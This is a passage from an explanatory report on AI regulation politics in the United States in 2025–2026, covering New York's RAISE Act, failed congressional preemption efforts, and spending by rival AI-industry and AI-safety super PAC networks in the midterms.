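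Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to sign the bill. The industry lobbied her for changes, while more than 150 parents wrote asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought the bill close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

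In both states, industry did much better with the governor than with the legislature. That may be partly because a governor answers for the whole state's economy, and because negotiations over a signature happen mostly in private, where voters and small groups have less influence. It's hard to tell how much the companies' spending contributed, since Hochul also had a good reason to avoid rules that conflicted with California's.

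### Two failed attempts at preemption in Congress

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported the moratorium. Safety groups such as ARI and Encode opposed it, along with child-safety campaigners, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it publicly.

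The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July. The margin is misleading because the fight had been close until the day before. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a big music industry, had agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for laws like her state's law against AI imitations of singers' voices. She then backed out, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and artists. Democrats, who all opposed the provision, needed only four Republican votes to remove it. Once it was clearly going to lose, even its main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted against it.

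Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and President Trump publicly called for a single national standard. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such a standard, more than three times what ARI had ever spent on lobbying. Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December.

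Safety groups can reasonably claim some credit, but they were defending existing state laws, which is easier than changing the law. In the model from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a poorly funded defender wins about three times in four. The second win is more impressive because, in the same model, a defender's chances fall from 88% to 29% when the president's administration is pushing for change. But the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and its managers were reluctant to endanger it over AI.

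Public opinion helped in both fights, but it can't fully explain the outcomes. Voters broadly favoured AI regulation when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Congress still hasn't passed a safety law. Opinion probably matters more when politicians have to vote publicly on something easy to describe, such as cancelling a state's child-protection laws.

The attorneys general and governors seem to have mattered most. They had their own reason to fight preemption, which would have taken away their powers, and Republican senators couldn't dismiss Republican governors as anti-business activists. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly found that allies in government were among the few resources linked to success. But these officials were protecting the right to make AI laws, and many of them would oppose a strict one. The artists and child-safety groups were also allies on this issue, but they didn't necessarily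 share the safety groups' fear of catastrophe.

The effect of lobbying skill is harder to separate from other factors. Someone had to tell these groups what the provision said and get them to object at the right time, the kind of work Green-Lowe wants to fund. Safety groups did some of it, but so did state legislators' associations and children's organisations with much longer experience in Washington. No one has shown that the moratorium would have survived without the safety groups.

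### Where preemption stands in December 2026

After Congress refused to act, Trump tried to bypass it. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center disputes the government's authority to take either step. By late November, Congress had passed no preemption law, and the courts hadn't settled the question.

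Pressure on states may work without a court victory. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The original law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's politicians already had doubts about it before the lawsuits, so the federal pressure may only have led them to act on those doubts.

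In Congress, the main proposal now combines preemption with safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would require the largest developers to accept independent audits and report serious incidents, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, the bill would bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on audits, incident reports or risk disclosure.

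Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Companies would then lose much of what they want from preemption, since they could still face different rules in every state. Broadband Breakfast expects the argument to continue in the new Congress, where the bill would have to be reintroduced.

Safety groups now need to pass legislation, and blocking bills gives them little practice at that. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and plan to propose independent testing of advanced models. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber,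 according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that a side seeking new policy against the administration's wishes had about a 6% chance of getting any of it within two years. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, is more optimistic. He told Reuters, whose report Claims Journal republished, that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year.

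## What happened when safety advocates built super PACs of their own?

The AI industry and its critics both spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, which would decide which members of Congress lobbyists had to persuade. Safety advocates had far more money for these elections than they had ever had for lobbying.

### A plan borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future follows a plan the cryptocurrency industry tried in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake. The industry built a fund so large that politicians would notice it before it spent anything. It then backed allies in both parties and attacked a few opponents as a warning to the rest. Crypto super PACs spent over $130 million on that year's general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins,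 digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary money. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) credits the spending for the law's passage.

Leading the Future shares a strategist, Josh Vlasto, with Fairshake. Its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. In October 2026 the network added a third arm, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. These four people supplied most of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker.

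By April 2026, the network itself said that it and its affiliates had raised much more, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be undisclosed money in its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, and some may be pledges that were never paid.

### Public First's answer

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First a few months after Leading the Future started. Carson told NOTUS that candidates shouldn't have to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy. He planned to spend $50 million against the industry's $100 million, and thought public opinion would make up the difference.

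The new network copied its rival's structure. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First, which works with both parties. In June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organisers attributed the surge in donations to the industry's attacks on candidates who want regulation.

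Leading the Future outspent the safety network in elections, even though that total made the two look about equal. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million spent by Leading the Future on 50 congressional races, and Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $23.3 million spent by the safety network on 14. The safety network's 501(c)(4) can't make election work its main activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. Anthropic, the group's largest known donor, also ruled out using its gifts for elections.

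### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers central Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary usually decides the seat. Leading the Future announced the next month that it would try to defeat him because of the bill. It later supported the final RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened, but kept spending against Bores because he had pushed the stronger version.

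Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million, while Citation Needed puts it at $13.2 million. The lower figure fits better with *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, since $13.2 million and $8.2 million add up to $21.4 million.

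Other groups also helped Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* counts more than $18 million from all the super PACs that favour tough AI rules, and Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* counts $19 million. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC spent nearly $2 million of that, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Adding Larsen's money to Public First's gives about $15 million, which may be where Sataua's figure comes from.

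The safety side therefore spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, Bores, came second. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won in June with 39% of the vote. No AI company spent much on Lasher, though former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher was already the favourite, so it isn't clear that either network's money decided the race.

Leading the Future gained little from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he also supports a halt to building data centres, which Bores did not. In his victory speech, he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company when protecting children, jobs and the environment. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think it was "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

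Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says the attack almost elected Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished only a few thousand votes behind. The attacks did make Bores famous. But little-known candidates often start with low numbers, and $18 million of friendly advertising would help almost anyone, so the rise in his support doesn't show how much of it came from the backlash.

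### Why winning most races proves little

Apart from the Bores race, both networks did very well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, according to CNBC. Public First had backed the winner in 10 of 11 races.

Fairshake's record shows how easily a super PAC can produce numbers like these. After the November election, Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the safe races from the close ones. Where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite, it won all 74 races. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

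A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who rarely lose.

But some of the money went to newcomers. In Texas, American Mission backed several Republicans in open primaries. It paid for nearly half of the advertising for Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who won his nomination, according to The Texas Tribune. The money may well have helped in these races, because primary voters can't choose by party.

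Research on persuasion supports the same conclusion. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to Congress, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact. Their best estimate of its average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero, but it was more effective in primaries. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money. Still, a network that wanted to change who sits in Congress had good reason to spend during the primaries.

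### A quiet general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, Sataua reports. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how much the public disliked AI.

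The groups may also have held back because persuasion has little effect in general elections. That doesn't explain why Leading the Future, which had $34 million in the bank in late October, was spending mostly on safe seats. It was most likely trying to win the goodwill of people who were about to enter Congress anyway.

It lost the close race on which it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The tracker has since raised the figure to $5.2 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

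Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had losses too. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer lost to Democratic Representative Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported with about $260,000. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Democrats did well across the country, so party probably explains these results better than AI money does.

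Leading the Future was losing donors' support before election day. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, as Hashim and Irwin report. An aide to another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving the super PAC anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

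### Who paid for the safety side?

Public First's critics say it serves Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and many news reports assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company said in April that it had barred this use. Anthropic disclosed this only after the newsletter asked whether the gift broke a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports, which made Public First look stronger than it was.

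In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action and said the group can't spend either gift on electing or defeating candidates at any level of government. These terms still leave some room to influence elections. Public First Action has run advertisements praising a New Jersey congressman and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards, which may not legally count as election work. Paying for education with Anthropic's money also frees other donations for campaigns. And because election work usually has to stay under half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, every dollar the group spends on education lets it spend nearly another dollar on elections.

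Anthropic's executives and staff gave about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, according to the tracker, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But most of the money behind Bores is harder to trace. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, which names its donors, and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, which doesn't, according to Axios. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors. Carson has said only that the group's donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

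Leading the Future also has a dark money arm, but the main donors to its super PACs are on the public record. The safety network, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, disclosed less about its donors than Leading the Future did.

Anthropic (2026) responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that good regulation would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That is a fair point, since the rules it wants would bind Anthropic too. By July it was asking for governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including its own. But a company can accept a burden that falls harder on its rivals, and the export controls Anthropic also supports would hold back Chinese competitors. Its motives make the policies easier to dismiss, though they don't determine whether the policies are good. White told Michigan Public that the fight mirrors the commercial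 rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Lasher treated the two companies as equally suspect in his victory speech.

Voters often couldn't tell that AI was at stake. An American Mission advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI, and The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements by AI super PACs on both sides don't mention it. Candidates who win with such advertisements can't claim that voters chose their AI policy. Carson says that the Bores fight made AI safety a more prominent issue. But around the time of that primary, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

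### Did the counterweight protect anyone?

Carson called the Bores result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed that a legislator whom the industry attacks will have wealthy supporters. Kovacevich answered that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." They disagree more about the race's effect on politicians than on voters, since both networks hope that other legislators will watch a race like this one and consider what it means for their own careers.

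The best evidence for Carson is how much Leading the Future changed after the primary. The network had set out to frighten supporters of regulation, and all the money it spent against candidates in the cycle went to opposing Bores. Days after the primary, a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to repeat that kind of attack. By October it was spending $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

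Public First's money may not have caused it. The attack had also given Bores free publicity and helped another candidate, whom the industry liked no better, to win. OpenAI's staff later revolted, and public anger about data centres grew. Hashim and Irwin think public opinion mattered most, though they also say that Leading the Future underestimated how much safety money would appear. Nobody seems to have tested the money's effect directly by checking whether more legislators sponsored AI safety bills after June than before, and whether the later sponsors had expected Public First to help them.

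Some politicians held to their positions on AI without needing safety super PACs to offset the industry's spending. Lasher kept his without help from either network. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He later won a seat in the state Senate after making the industry's political money a theme of his campaign.

It would also be hard to protect many politicians at this price. Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", but his super PACs spent more than half of their total on Bores. Even if the group could use its whole $80 million for elections, it could pay for only about six campaigns of that size, so it can keep the promise only as long as the industry doesn't attack many legislators at once.

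Matching the AI industry's money could also lead the industry to spend more. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for AI laws. Public First then formed in response to Leading the Future, and newer safety groups followed in 2026. One of them, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October, while Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Carson said in June that he would "welcome another fight like Bores".

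So far, the industry's main network hasn't kept up, but its backers could easily afford to. Bores described $100 million as a venture capital investment for people whose returns could be in the trillions. Some of the industry's money has gone to state races. Meta alone is putting $65 million into super PACs that oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. That is nearly three times what Public First's super PACs spent on congressional races.

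Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million. Before the election, Hashim expected it to regroup and return in 2028 with a more partisan plan. Carson has said his side will still be supporting candidates then.
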